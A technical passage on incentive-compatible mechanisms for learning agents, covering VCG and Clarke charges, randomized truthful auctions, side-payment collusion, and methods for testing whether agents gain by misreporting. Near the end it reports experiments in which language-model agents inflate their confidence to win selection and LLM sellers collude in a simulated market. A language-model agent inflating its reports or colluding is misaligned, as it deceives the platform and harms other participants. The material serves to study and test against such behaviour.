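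This gives users a reason to lie to their own agents. A user who values the item at 0.4 and faces a rival who values it at 0.5 always loses if it tells its agent the truth. If it enters 1 instead, the agents behave as before, so the user wins, pays about 0.27 and gains about 0.13 per auction. The item then goes to the user who values it less. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations, users gained more when they exaggerated more. An agent with a higher entered value stops making low bids sooner, which leaves its rival less time to learn. A developer who trains an agent by reward could do the same by inflating the reward for winning.

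The same thing could happen with the two schedules. If B's learner spreads its reports evenly between 0 and 3, and C's between 0 and 1, A pays 2 on average for X instead of 4. If A values X at only 3, Y should win. But if A's user enters 5, A can get X, pay about 2 and gain about 1, while the group loses 1.

A rule that isn't truthful can still remove users' reason to lie to their agents. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so an honest bid earns nothing and agents have to bid below their values to profit. Kolumbus and Nisan consider two mean-based learners, which rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. They prove that if the bidding settles into a stable pattern, the high bidder wins and pays close to the low bidder's value. The high bidder has a reason to lower its bid whenever it can, so the low bidder has a reason to keep bidding close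 to its value. With this outcome, users have no reason to misreport to their agents, even though the agents themselves shade their bids.

First-price rules can still reward misreporting. Kolumbus and Nisan also simulated a first-price sale of two advertising slots to users with equal values. One user gained by exaggerating its value as much as possible and the other by understating its value somewhat. Their misreports cut the seller's share of the total value from 31% to 11%.

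### When learners do reach honest bids

The low bidder stops learning because the same agent wins every time. In 2021, Feng and colleagues found that no-regret learners in second-price auctions reach honest bids if each bidder draws a new value every round. A bidder that usually loses will then sometimes face a weak rival and learn what it gives up by bidding too low. Kolumbus and Nisan note that the result also holds if all the agents first bid at random for long enough.

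Whether agents settle on honest reports also depends on their learning rates, which determine how strongly each round's payoffs change the weights. Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) prove in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* that if the winner learns at least as fast as the runner-up, the runner-up's average bid stays below its value. This holds for a broad class of deterministic truthful auctions, including second-price auctions. In a second-price auction, the runner-up does reach honest bids if it learns much faster than the winner.

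The reason is that the runner-up gets useful information only until the winner stops making low bids. If the winner's learning rate is $\eta_W$, this takes a number of rounds proportional to $1/\eta_W$. Suppose that by then the runner-up's honest bid has earned a total of $1/\eta_W$ more than some lower bid. With a learning rate of $\eta_R$, multiplicative weights makes the honest bid

$$e^{\eta_R/\eta_W}$$

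times as likely as the lower one. If the rates are equal, this is only about 2.7. If the runner-up learns ten times as fast, it is about 22,000.

A manager can't easily use this result, because it doesn't know in advance which agent will be the runner-up. If the users choose learning rates before their values are drawn from the same distribution, the runner-up learns no faster than the winner at least half the time. The runner-up's user also has no direct reason to choose a faster learner, since that agent loses the auction anyway.

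A Q-learning agent estimates the value of each action and, in its basic form, updates only the estimate for the action it took. Simulations by Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) and Rawat (2023) found that such agents reached honest bids in second-price auctions but kept prices low in first-price ones. Kolumbus and Nisan found the opposite for multiplicative weights. A manager that doesn't know how its agents learn therefore can't tell from the auction rule alone whether they will become honest.

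### Making every lie costly

The manager can instead change the rule so that honesty is strictly better than any other report, whatever the other agents do. Aggarwal and colleagues call an auction with this property strictly incentive-compatible, and they use randomness to create one. Without randomness, a small change in a bid usually changes neither the winner nor the price, so many bids give the bidder the same payoff.

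One way to do this for A, B and C is for the manager to apply the Clarke rule in 95% of rounds. In the other 5%, it picks one agent at random and draws a price between 0 and 6. If the agent's report for its preferred schedule is above the price, the manager runs that schedule and charges the agent the price. Otherwise it runs the other schedule and charges nothing. The agents don't know which kind of round it is when they report.

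B now has a reason to report exactly 3. If it reports 1, it misses Y at prices between 1 and 3 and loses a third of a point on average whenever the manager picks B. If it reports 5, it buys Y at prices between 3 and 5 and loses the same amount. The random rounds sometimes result in Y, which lowers the group's average total by about 0.014 per round.

This resembles Huh and Kandasamy's commitment mechanism, which uses occasional rounds to deter forward-looking agents from lying. Here the purpose is to give myopic learners information that the ordinary rounds don't provide.

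Aggarwal and colleagues prove that mean-based no-regret learners converge to honest bids in any strictly truthful auction, whatever their learning rates. Mixing a strictly truthful auction with an ordinary truthful one gives another strictly truthful auction, and the share of rounds that use the first can shrink toward zero as the number of rounds grows. Each agent then learns to bid the value its user entered, regardless of what the other users enter, and a user's average gain from lying to their own agent shrinks toward zero.

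The random rounds reduce revenue, but using fewer of them slows down learning. Write $q$ for the share of random rounds and $T$ for the total number of rounds. With the usual learning rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, an honest bid must get ahead by a total of about $\sqrt{T}$ before the learner clearly favours it. Each round adds an average advantage proportional to $q$, so learning takes about $\sqrt{T}/q$ rounds. The seller loses revenue during that time, and it also loses about $q$ per round from the random sales. Leaving out constants, the total loss is

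$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{q} + qT.$$

This is smallest when $q = T^{-1/4}$, which gives a loss of order $T^{3/4}$. Aggarwal and colleagues define this loss, which they call auctioneer regret, as the shortfall in revenue compared with a second-price auction with honest bids. They prove that no truthful auction can achieve a better rate if the seller must use the same rule in every round.

The seller does better by starting with a strictly truthful auction, waiting until the agents have learned to bid honestly, and then switching once to the ordinary second-price auction. This reduces the regret to order $\sqrt{T}$. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, it falls from about 32,000 to 1,000. The seller must choose when to switch before seeing any bids, because otherwise an agent could influence the later rule. No schedule can improve on $\sqrt{T}$, since agents with this learning rate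 hardly change their bids in the first $\sqrt{T}$ rounds.

The regret bounds apply to two bidders whose values never change and who find out after each round what every possible bid would have earned. If values change after the switch, a learner may again have no reason to report honestly. For example, if B's value for Y fell from 3 to 2, X would still win and B's learner would have no reason to lower its report. A would then pay 1 too much until the next training phase.

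Revenue is also a poor measure for a manager whose only goal is to maximize total value. When users enter their true values, the high bidder still wins, so the low bidder's understated bids don't reduce total value. They do harm when they give a user a reason to exaggerate, or when the manager treats the bids as estimates of value. If B and C reported 1.5 and 0.5 on average, a manager that relied on those reports would value Y at 2 instead of 4.

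### Rules without bad equilibria

Some rules avoid the problem without random rounds. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, call a rule secure if honesty is a dominant strategy and every Nash equilibrium leads to the same result as honest reports. They prove that a truthful rule is secure exactly when it has the rectangular property. A rule has this property if false reports lead to the same outcome and transfers as honest ones whenever no agent would gain or lose by switching alone to the truth.

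The Clarke charge fails the test because it has a bad equilibrium in which A reports 0 for X and B reports 10 for Y. No agent gains by switching to a truthful report, but the outcome is Y instead of X. The rectangular property also rules out the case where B changes A's charge without affecting B's own payoff.

Some Groves rules are secure when the manager chooses from a continuous range. Suppose two agents share a machine that can run at any speed. Each agent loses the square of the difference between the actual speed and the speed it prefers. The manager uses the average of the two reported speeds and pays each agent the other's reported value, with $h_i$ set to zero. If agent 1 prefers speed $r_1$ and the agents report $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$, agent 1 ends up with

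$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\hat r_1-r_1)^2+(\hat r_2-r_1)^2\right].$$

Agent 1 can't affect the second term, so it does best by making the first term zero. A report that is wrong by 2 lowers its reward by 2, whatever the other agent reports. Every lie lowers the agent's reward because every change in a report changes the speed.

With only two schedules, most small changes in a report have no effect. Saijo and colleagues prove that if there are two outcomes and an agent's value can be any number, no secure rule always picks the outcome with the higher total value, even if the manager can run a surplus or a deficit. The manager of A, B and C must therefore sometimes choose the worse schedule, as it does in the random rounds, or accept a rule with bad equilibria.

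Security is a property of equilibria, but it also helps with no-regret learners. In the long run, such a learner earns at least as much on average as it would have by always telling the truth. Under a truthful rule, telling the truth would have earned at least as much in every round, so the learner's actual reports must have earned the same as honest ones in almost every round. The rectangular property then guarantees the honest outcome in almost every round. This argument requires fixed valuations and a finite list of possible reports. Saijo and colleagues use a similar comparison with truth-telling to extend their result to agents whose reports are correlated.

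### How often people report honestly

Saijo, Cason and Sjostrom (2003), in *Secure Implementation Experiments*, compared a secure rule with the pivotal mechanism, which has many equilibria. The pivotal mechanism applies the Clarke charge to a yes-or-no decision about a public project. The project was worth −6 to one player and 8 to the other, so it should have gone ahead. The secure rule was the one for choosing a speed, here used to set the level of a public good for two players who preferred levels of 12 and 17.

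Saijo and Yamato (2007) describe the design and results in *セキュア遂行* ("Secure Implementation"). The experimenters ran sessions of 20 people in Tokyo and at Purdue University, and each person faced a different opponent in every round. Participants saw only a table of what they would earn from each combination of choices, not the rules themselves, so the two rules were equally easy to understand.

Both players chose their dominant strategies in 146 of 180 pairs (81%) under the secure rule, but in only 90 of 180 pairs (50%) under the pivotal mechanism. Only one pair under the pivotal mechanism ended up in a bad equilibrium, although bad equilibria made up 165 of the 625 possible combinations of choices. Another 60 pairs reached other equilibria in which the project still went ahead. The remaining 29 pairs were not in equilibrium, and none of them got the project.

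*The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Homma, Shen and colleagues, 2018) also used payoff tables, this time showing both players' earnings. The project cost 20, shared equally, and was worth 9 to one player and 13 to the other. Forty people played 20 rounds under the pivotal mechanism, which gave 400 pairs. Both players chose dominant strategies in 61% of pairs. At least 93% of pairs got the project, compared with 79% under a simpler scheme in which players offered money and the project went ahead if the offers covered its cost.

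The first player always earned the same amount from reporting 8 as from reporting the true value of 9, but the choice could affect the second player. If the second player also chose a dominant strategy, they ended up with 170 points when the first player reported 8 and 180 when the first player reported 9. The first player chose 8 in 56% of rounds and 9 in only 18%. The same might happen under a learned manager if agents have no stake in each other's charges.

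Honesty was less common in experiments that explained the rules. Homma and colleagues describe a study by Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) in which groups of five or ten people used the pivotal mechanism and fewer than 10% of bids were truthful. Kawagoe and Mori found in 2001 that adding payoff tables to the explanation raised the rate of truthful bids from 16% to 47%, so part of the problem was that people didn't understand the rule. Learning programs don't need to understand it, but they still face the ties that remained in the payoff-table experiments.

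People also make different mistakes from the simulated bidders. Saijo (2004) notes in *Design Science* that people usually bid above their values in second-price experiments. Kolumbus and Nisan's agents couldn't overbid, so their results provide little evidence about learners that can.

### Lies that agents tell together

Overbidding is especially useful to agents that lie together. Suppose B and C each report 5 for Y while A reports honestly. Y wins 10 to 5. The Clarke rule charges B nothing, because A and C's reported total is 5 with or without B. C pays nothing for the same reason. Compared with honesty, B gains 3, C gains 1 and A loses 1. The group's total falls from 5 to 4.

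An agent that told this lie alone would lose by it. B would lose 1, as before, and C would also lose 1, because it would pay 2 for something worth 1. But once both report 5, neither gains by going back to the truth. Learners that reached these reports by chance could therefore keep making them without any agreement between them.

The random rounds would break up this accidental collusion. While C reports 5, B can lower its report to 3 without losing Y, which keeps it from overpaying when the manager picks it. C then loses 1 in each ordinary round by exaggerating, so it also returns to reporting truthfully. Deliberate collusion is much harder to stop. If B and C agree to keep lying, together they gain almost 4 in each ordinary round, far more than they lose in the random ones.

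Agents may not need to agree in advance if they can pay each other. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) let each user decide how much its agent will pay the others for each combination of actions. The agents then learn as usual, counting these payments as part of their rewards. Payments from another agent can steer learners, just as payments from a manager can.

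Take a second-price auction between agents with values of 1 and 0.5. The high bidder's user sets two payments:

- The agent pays its rival 0.01 whenever it bids 1 itself and the rival bids 0.
- If the agent bids anything other than 1, it pays the rival a large sum.

The second payment makes 1 the only sensible bid for the user's own agent, so the agent soon learns to bid 1 and never triggers the payment. The rival then can't win without paying more than the item is worth to it, so it does best to bid 0 and collect 0.01. The high bidder gets the item for nothing and keeps 0.99. It would have kept 0.5 with honest bids, or about 0.73 against a learner without side payments.

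Kolumbus and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind is an approximate equilibrium among the users for any number of bidders, provided the highest value is not tied. The seller earns nothing after the first learning rounds. There may be other equilibria, but none in which all users go without side payments.

In a first-price auction, side payments reduce revenue but don't eliminate it. With the same two values, the high bidder does best to pay its rival 0.25 each time the rival bids 0. The high bidder's average profit rises from 0.5 to about 0.56, and the rival's rises from 0 to 0.25. The rival wins some of the auctions, so total value falls too. Simulations of 100,000 auctions closely matched these predictions.

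In the second-price example, the item still goes to the bidder who values it most, so the payments might be acceptable if the manager's goal doesn't include revenue. But the same scheme can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose X is worth only 3 to A, and A's user commits its agent to reporting 5. If B and C reported honestly, A would pay 4 for X and lose 1. If A pays them 0.01 each to report 0, and their learners never report above their true values, A gets X with no Clarke charge and keeps 2.98. The group gets 3 instead of 4. B and C could afford to pay A to give up X, since Y is worth more to them than X is to A, but they would have to arrange this themselves.

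Random rounds offer little protection against side payments. In the design with 5% random rounds, B loses about 0.0125 per round by reporting 0, and C loses about 0.0014. When X is worth 5 to A, A can cover both losses by paying about 0.014 per round, and avoid a charge of 4 in almost every round. The manager could use more random rounds, but it would then choose the worse schedule more often.

An agent can also collude with itself by using a false identity. If B registers a second account and reports 5 for Y from each, Y wins and neither account pays, even if A and C are honest. A manager that creates its own agents can prevent this by counting them, but a manager of an open market needs some way to check which accounts belong to the same owner.

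## Testing whether agents gain by misreporting

Delays, random rounds and separate trials each remove one reason to lie. A designer who builds them into a learned manager still has to check whether any profitable lie remains, because the payments now depend on trained parameters and past data. For each agent, the designer measures the payoff from its best lie minus its payoff from honesty. Some lies raise an agent's payoff immediately, while others do so only over many rounds or only when two agents lie together, so the designer needs several tests.

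### Searching against a frozen manager

In the simplest test, the tester stops the manager from learning and examines one agent at a time. The tester draws valuations for all the agents, keeps the others' reports fixed, and tries many reports for the chosen agent. If any of them earns that agent more than the true report, the rule is not truthful. To test whether truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, the tester repeats the search with dishonest reports from the others.

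*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) criticises an experiment that switched every agent from honest to exaggerated reports at once, because this design cannot show what one agent gains by lying while the others' reports stay the same. The paper recommends searching a continuous range of reports for each agent's best reply, and publishing the largest gain from lying as well as the average.

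The average and largest gains from lying can differ widely. For example, the badly trained manager counts X as worth 2 less to A than A reports. If A values X at 5 and the others' total value for Y is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, A gains by lying only when that total is between 3 and 5. A's average gain is 0.2 per round, but its largest gain is almost 2.

A search can also miss the lie completely. When the others value Y at 4, A gets nothing from any report below 6, and 1 from any report above 6. Many searches use gradient ascent, which makes small changes in whichever direction raises the payoff. If the search starts at the true value of 5, no small change raises A's payoff, so it stops there and finds no gain.

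Learned auctions have this problem on a larger scale. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* repeated the search for profitable lies in several RegretNet-type auctions. In one test, three bidders competed for ten items, each worth at most 1 to a bidder. For an auction called RegretFormer, the original search had found an average gain of 0.005 from lying, and a better search found 0.366, about 70 times as much. The original search had started from a single random report. The estimate for RegretNet itself, whose original search used 1,000 starting points, did not change.

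A better search first finds the best lie about each item separately, then starts gradient ascent from those lies. With five bidders, it took about an hour to match a result that otherwise took 217 hours. The first step also provides a check on estimates of the gain from lying, since the best lie overall must gain at least as much as the best lie about one item. One auction's published estimate was 0.0016, but lies about single items already gained 0.0022, so the original search must have missed more profitable lies.

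### Testing a manager that keeps learning

To find lies that benefit an agent in later rounds, the tester trains an agent to exploit the manager while the manager continues to update. This agent's objective must include all of its raw rewards and transfers over a long horizon. The tester runs the system twice from the same starting point, once with the exploiting agent and once with an honest one, and compares the two agents' total payoffs.

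The manager that charges A 90% of the surplus implied by its past reports would pass a frozen test but could fail this one.

Ordinary learning rules can create such incentives without any fee. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) gives an example in which a learner combines predictions from ten forecasters and uses gradient descent to update the weight it gives each one. One forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the others all report 0%. The first forecaster can expect more weight in the next round if it reports 61% instead of 60%.

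The test has to run long enough for the agent to gain from lying. When A spoils a trial of schedule Y, it loses 2 at first and then saves 2 in every ordinary round. If the tester stopped after the trial, A would appear to lose by lying.

An exploiting agent may also fail because it learns badly. When a reward arrives many rounds after a lie, the agent has difficulty connecting the two. The tester can check for this by building a known weakness, such as the 90% fee, into a copy of the manager. If the agent cannot find the planted weakness, its failure against the real manager is only weak evidence that agents cannot gain by misreporting.

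A more direct test checks whether A's past reports can change the term $h_i$ in its own charge. It has four steps:

1. Save the manager's training data and the current round's reports.
2. Change only A's past reports, for example from 5 to 4.1, which would have left every past outcome the same.
3. Retrain the manager on the altered data.
4. Give both managers the same current reports and, if they choose the same outcome, compare A's charges.

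With the 90% fee, A's charge falls from 4.9 to 4.09 even though X runs both times. Retraining can change a charge by chance, so the tester should also retrain several times on the original data. A difference larger than this random variation shows that A can influence its own $h_i$, but A still might not profit, because changing the past reports might have cost it more than it saves now.

This test misses influence that passes through other agents. If A spoiled the trials of Y, the false values are in the rewards of B and C, which the tester has not changed. To find this influence, the tester must rerun the environment with A behaving differently.

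### Pairs that coordinate and learners that stop early

Testing one agent at a time cannot find the lie that B and C tell together under the Clarke charge, when each reports 5 for Y. The tester therefore has to search over pairs of reports or train two exploiting agents together. If agents can pay one another, the tester rewards each with the pair's combined payoff, and otherwise with its own.

The Clarke charge is known to reward joint lies by pairs of agents, so testing pairs is useful mainly for measuring how much a particular manager could lose. The test also leaves out larger groups. With ten agents, pairs make up only 45 of the 1,013 possible groups of two or more.

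Language-model agents need this test both when they can message each other and when they can't. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language models played the buyers and sellers in a simulated metals market. The sellers colluded significantly more when they could exchange messages in natural language. Using different models as sellers did not always reduce collusion.

The last test uses ordinary learners not trained to exploit the manager. The tester varies their algorithms, learning rates and starting points, and records the reports they settle on. The total reward alone would not reveal that B reports 1 instead of 3 for Y, because X runs either way. The result applies only to the kinds of learner tested.

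### Why a failed search is not a proof

One profitable lie is enough to show that agents can gain by misreporting, but no matter how many unprofitable lies a tester finds, an untried one might still be profitable. If a lie is profitable in only one of every 10,000 possible situations, a tester who draws 1,000 at random has about a 90% chance of missing it. An agent, however, can wait for the right situation and then lie.

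When there are few possibilities, the tester can check them all. If A, B and C each have one value, a whole number from 0 to 10, there are 1,331 combinations of true values and 39,930 single-agent lies. Checking every lie would show whether any agent can gain by lying alone in a single round, as long as values and reports stay within those limits. But over 100 rounds, one agent could send $11^{100}$ different sequences of reports, even if its reports didn't depend on what the others do.

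*Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) uses integer programming to prove, for some neural networks, an upper limit on how much a bidder could gain from any lie at a given set of valuations. This doesn't require trying every report, but each set of valuations needs a separate calculation. Dube (2026) proves in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* that calculating an agent's average gain exactly is intractable in general when there are too many possible valuations to list.

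The alternative is to estimate the gain from misreporting on a sample of valuations. Halving the sampling error takes roughly four times as many valuations. But as Dube points out, the statistical guarantee covers only the error that comes from sampling valuations. If the search misses the best lie at each valuation, more samples will not correct the estimate.

A certificate also applies to only one version of the software. If an update to the manager changes every payoff by at most $\Delta$, an agent's largest gain from lying can rise by at most $2\Delta$, because the payoff from honesty may fall while the payoff from the lie rises. The designer could therefore keep using an old certificate for a while if updates change payoffs only slightly. But a small change in the manager's estimates can change the schedule and shift payoffs sharply, so the designer has to bound the change in payoffs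 directly.

### Language models that inflate their confidence

In their confidence experiments, Zhou and colleagues had six language-model agents answer each web-search query and compete for two places, which went to the agents that reported the highest confidence. They recorded each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence before offering any benefit for selection, so only the final confidence report could change.

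Over 200 queries, agents' reports were 0.218 higher on average when they benefited from being selected than when they got a neutral request to report again. Of the agents whose initial confidence was below the cutoff for selection, 95.8% raised their reports enough to cross it. When the platform also paid agents a score for accuracy, the average increase fell to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

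The neutral request is an important control because agents' second reports differed from their first by 0.185 on average even when they had nothing to gain. A test that compared only the first and final reports would have counted this ordinary variation as lying.

The accuracy score failed because the prize for selection is all or nothing, while the penalty for a small lie is tiny. Suppose an agent believes its answer is right with probability $q$ and reports $r$. The score is

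$$\eta\left[1-(r-y)^2\right],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the score. A score of this kind is called strictly proper, because reporting $r=q$ is the only way to maximise its average. If the agent reports $q+d$ instead, it loses $\eta d^2$ on average. If this wins it a place worth $b$, lying pays whenever

$$b > \eta d^2.$$

With $b=0.04$ and $\eta=1$, an agent gains from any overstatement below 0.2 that wins it a place. Quadrupling the weight $\eta$ lowers this limit to 0.1, but no finite weight removes the incentive to misreport, because an agent just below the cutoff needs only a very small overstatement. Zhou and colleagues call this threshold manipulation.

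Agents with accurate beliefs are not necessarily more honest. In a replay of the experiment, a program chose the report with the highest expected payoff for each agent. Under the accuracy score alone, the reports for the two DeepSeek agents differed from their beliefs by 0.668 on average, compared with about 0.2 for the less accurate Qwen agents. The size of this difference depended on how far an agent was from the cutoff, so the result does not show that DeepSeek is more inclined to lie.

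### Audited pivot scoring, term by term

To remove the reason to inflate, Zhou and colleagues make the transfer

$$T_i = -G_i(a) - p_i + \frac{z_i}{\rho}\left[x_i(a)\,y_i + \eta S(r_i,y_i)\right].$$

Here $a$ is the platform's selection, $\rho$ is the chance of an audit, and $z_i$ is 1 if the platform audits agent $i$'s answer and 0 otherwise. $S$ is the accuracy score before weighting.

**Benefit offset.** $G_i(a)$ is what selection is worth to the agent, so subtracting it cancels that benefit.

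**Random audits.** The platform sets the chance of an audit, $\rho$, before it sees the reports, and it may audit answers that it did not select. Dividing each audited credit by $\rho$ keeps the average payment the same as if the platform checked everything. At a 30% audit rate, each audited credit is multiplied by about 3.3. Payments vary more when audits are rarer. At a 10% rate in the web-search task, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as with full auditing, and the platform audited nobody in more than half the rounds.

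The Clarke charge $p_i$ is calculated from the reported confidence. The audited credit $x_i(a)y_i$ gives the agent its own share of the value, where $x_i(a)$ is the weight of the agent's place, or zero if it has no place. Together, these two terms give the agent an incentive to favor the selection that is best for the group.

Suppose one place with weight 1 is available, A believes its answer has a 0.5 chance of being right, and B reports 0.6. If A reports 0.61, it takes the place and earns an average credit of 0.5 but pays 0.6. It loses 0.1, plus the small penalty from the accuracy score.

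Without the proper score, A could report anything below 0.6 and lose the place without penalty. Zhou and colleagues found that the range of equally good reports under the other terms averaged 0.459 wide in their tests. In one case, an agent with a true belief of 0.165 could do equally well by reporting anything from 0.01 to 0.36.

If the platform knows the benefit exactly, the benefit offset and the audited score are enough on their own to make the honest report the only best one. This simpler scheme, called compensated proper scoring, comes from 2011 work by Craig Boutilier. The Clarke charge and the audited credit make agents lose more from lies that change the selection. In the one-place example, A loses only about 0.012 by reporting 0.61 under the simpler scheme with $\eta=1$, but about 0.112 under the full one.

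When a tool listed the payoffs for the models, they crossed the cutoff less often under the full mechanism (0.8%) than under compensated scoring (2.1%), but compensated scoring, the simpler scheme, reproduced the honest selection more often (92.5% against 85.5%).

The models' mistakes help explain this. They chose the report with the highest payoff 93.7% of the time under compensated scoring but 86.7% under the full mechanism, although the payoffs were listed for them. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) found that small reasoning models bidding in auctions also sometimes passed over the best bid, even when the values in their own written reasoning ranked it first. A tester should therefore compare payoffs before treating a false report as a successful lie.

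The full mechanism was less sensitive to random noise in the payoff calculations. With noise added, false reports changed the selection 11.2% of the time under the full mechanism, compared with 18.6% under the simpler one.

Both schemes depend heavily on the platform knowing how much an agent gains from being selected. When the platform's figure was wrong by 5%, the full mechanism reproduced the honest selection only 46.5% of the time and compensated scoring did so about 15% of the time, compared with 100% when the figure was exact. In practice, selection might also bring an agent benefits that the platform cannot measure, such as new customers or a better reputation.

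The guarantee covers only the current round and assumes the agents' answers are fixed. It does not cover an agent that cares about later rounds or changes its answer to improve its chances of selection. Zhou and colleagues also leave out collusion, and their platform does not learn its payment rule from the agents' reports. Their experiments test whether individual agents lie under a fixed rule, so tests are still needed for managers that learn from reports and for pairs of agents that coordinate.

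### Language models in VCG auctions

A language model can misreport its value in an auction without gaining anything. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) ran 30 single-item VCG auctions with each of two models. Each auction had three bidders, and the two highest values were 90 and 65. The agent with the highest value won every auction. It bid exactly 90 every time with Llama 4 Scout, but only once with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, whose winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

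The false bids in Albayaydh and Zhao's auction gained the agents nothing. The winner's own bid does not affect its price, and the same agent would have won with an honest bid. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the auction's strategy-proofness held for one model and barely at all for the other, but strategy-proofness means that no agent can gain by lying. Their own definition of a violation is a false report that changes the outcome in the agent's favour, and none of the winning bids did so.

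The errors could still matter with closer competition. If the second-highest value had been 80, an agent that valued the item at 90 but bid 75 would have lost it and missed a gain of 10. Testing only auctions with a clear winner would not reveal this loss.

The format of the auction also affects how honestly models bid. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compared sealed second-price auctions with an ascending clock, in which the price rises and each bidder decides whether to stay or leave. The last remaining bidder pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out, so both formats reward honesty. With values between 0 and 49, four older models bid too low in the sealed auction, by 0.5 to 5.3 on average. The clock reduced these errors to between 0.1 and 1.2.

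A clock auction makes the best strategy easier to see. While the price is below a bidder's value, staying is never worse than leaving, because the bidder can still leave later without paying. In a sealed-bid auction, the bidder has to work out that its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. More capable models were already close to truthful, so this kind of correction matters less for them.

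Zhu and colleagues also improved the models' sealed bids by listing the possible payoffs or explaining why honesty was safe. The models' written plans did not show a matching improvement in strategic understanding. A tester therefore has to judge honesty from a model's bids rather than its explanation.

The user may also lie, even if the agent bids perfectly. Dube asked 25 language models to bid for clients in a first-price auction and then reduced their bids without telling them. Any part of a bid above 40 counted at 40%. A client that valued the item at 200 would ideally bid 100. If the client reported its true value, a typical model bid 100, which was reduced to 64. If the client claimed a value of 380, the model bid 190, which was reduced to the ideal 100.

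With each of the 25 models, clients could gain by exaggerating to the model. Five of the models were also tested in a second-price auction, where clients still gained by exaggerating even though the auction itself was truthful. If a model had information about the cap and chose the best bid it could get through, the client would have no reason to lie. A full test should therefore vary what users tell their agents as well as what the agents report to the manager.

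### Preferences that depend on the prompt

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argues that VCG cannot be truthful for language-model agents because their preferences depend on their prompts. A model that checks whether a company follows regulations may prefer a lenient interpretation under the company's prompt and a strict one under an auditor's. Guo's theorem states that, for any payment scheme, some choice of prompts gives an agent a reason to lie. The proof runs as follows:

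1. Under its current prompt, an agent values outcome $a$ at $D$ more than outcome $a'$. Under another prompt, it would prefer $a'$.
2. The other agents together value $a$ at $\alpha$ more than $a'$. An honest report leads to $a$, while the report that the agent would make under the other prompt leads to $a'$.
3. The agent keeps its current prompt but sends the other report. It loses $D$ because it gets $a'$.
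4. Its payment falls by $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is greater than $D$, the lie pays.

The fourth step is wrong because the proof reverses the sign of the Clarke charge. The proof sets the charge to what the others get from the chosen outcome minus what they could have had without the agent, so an agent that harms the others would receive money instead of paying.

Suppose A values X at 5 more than Y, and the others together value X at 6 more than Y. If everyone reports honestly, X is chosen and A pays nothing. If A lies and gets Y chosen, A loses 5 and the others lose 6. Under Guo's formula, A then receives 6, for a net gain of 1, whereas under the real Clarke charge A pays 6, for a net loss of 11.

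With the correct sign, the agent loses $D+\alpha$ by lying. This loss is never negative, because the manager would not have chosen $a$ on honest reports if the group as a whole preferred $a'$.

The agent's preferences also never change in the proof, and the second prompt only supplies a false report. An agent with fixed preferences could send the same report, so if the argument were valid, it would refute VCG for every agent.

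Prompt-dependent preferences cause a different problem. The Groves proof assumes that each agent has the same valuation when it reports and when it receives the outcome. A language model can meet this condition if its prompt stays the same throughout. But suppose A honestly reports a value of 5 for X, and a new prompt then lowers that value to 2. A pays 4 and ends with −2. This loss is not evidence that VCG rewards lying, because A's valuation changed and the theorem requires it to stay fixed.

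Guo recommends replacing VCG with mechanisms such as the ascending clock, where agents can more easily see that honesty is their best strategy. Zhu and colleagues' results support this for models that misunderstand sealed bids. But a clock would not make an agent's preferences stable, so an agent whose prompt changed while the price was rising could still stay in too long or leave too early.

Before searching for lies, a tester can check whether an agent's preferences are stable by asking for the same values several times, in different words and with nothing at stake. If A's value for X varies between 4.5 and 5.5, X wins each time and A still pays 4. If it varies between 2 and 5, the wording can decide which schedule runs, and the tester has no single true value to compare A's reports with. The designer then has to decide whose valuation counts, for example by using the value that A's user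 entered.
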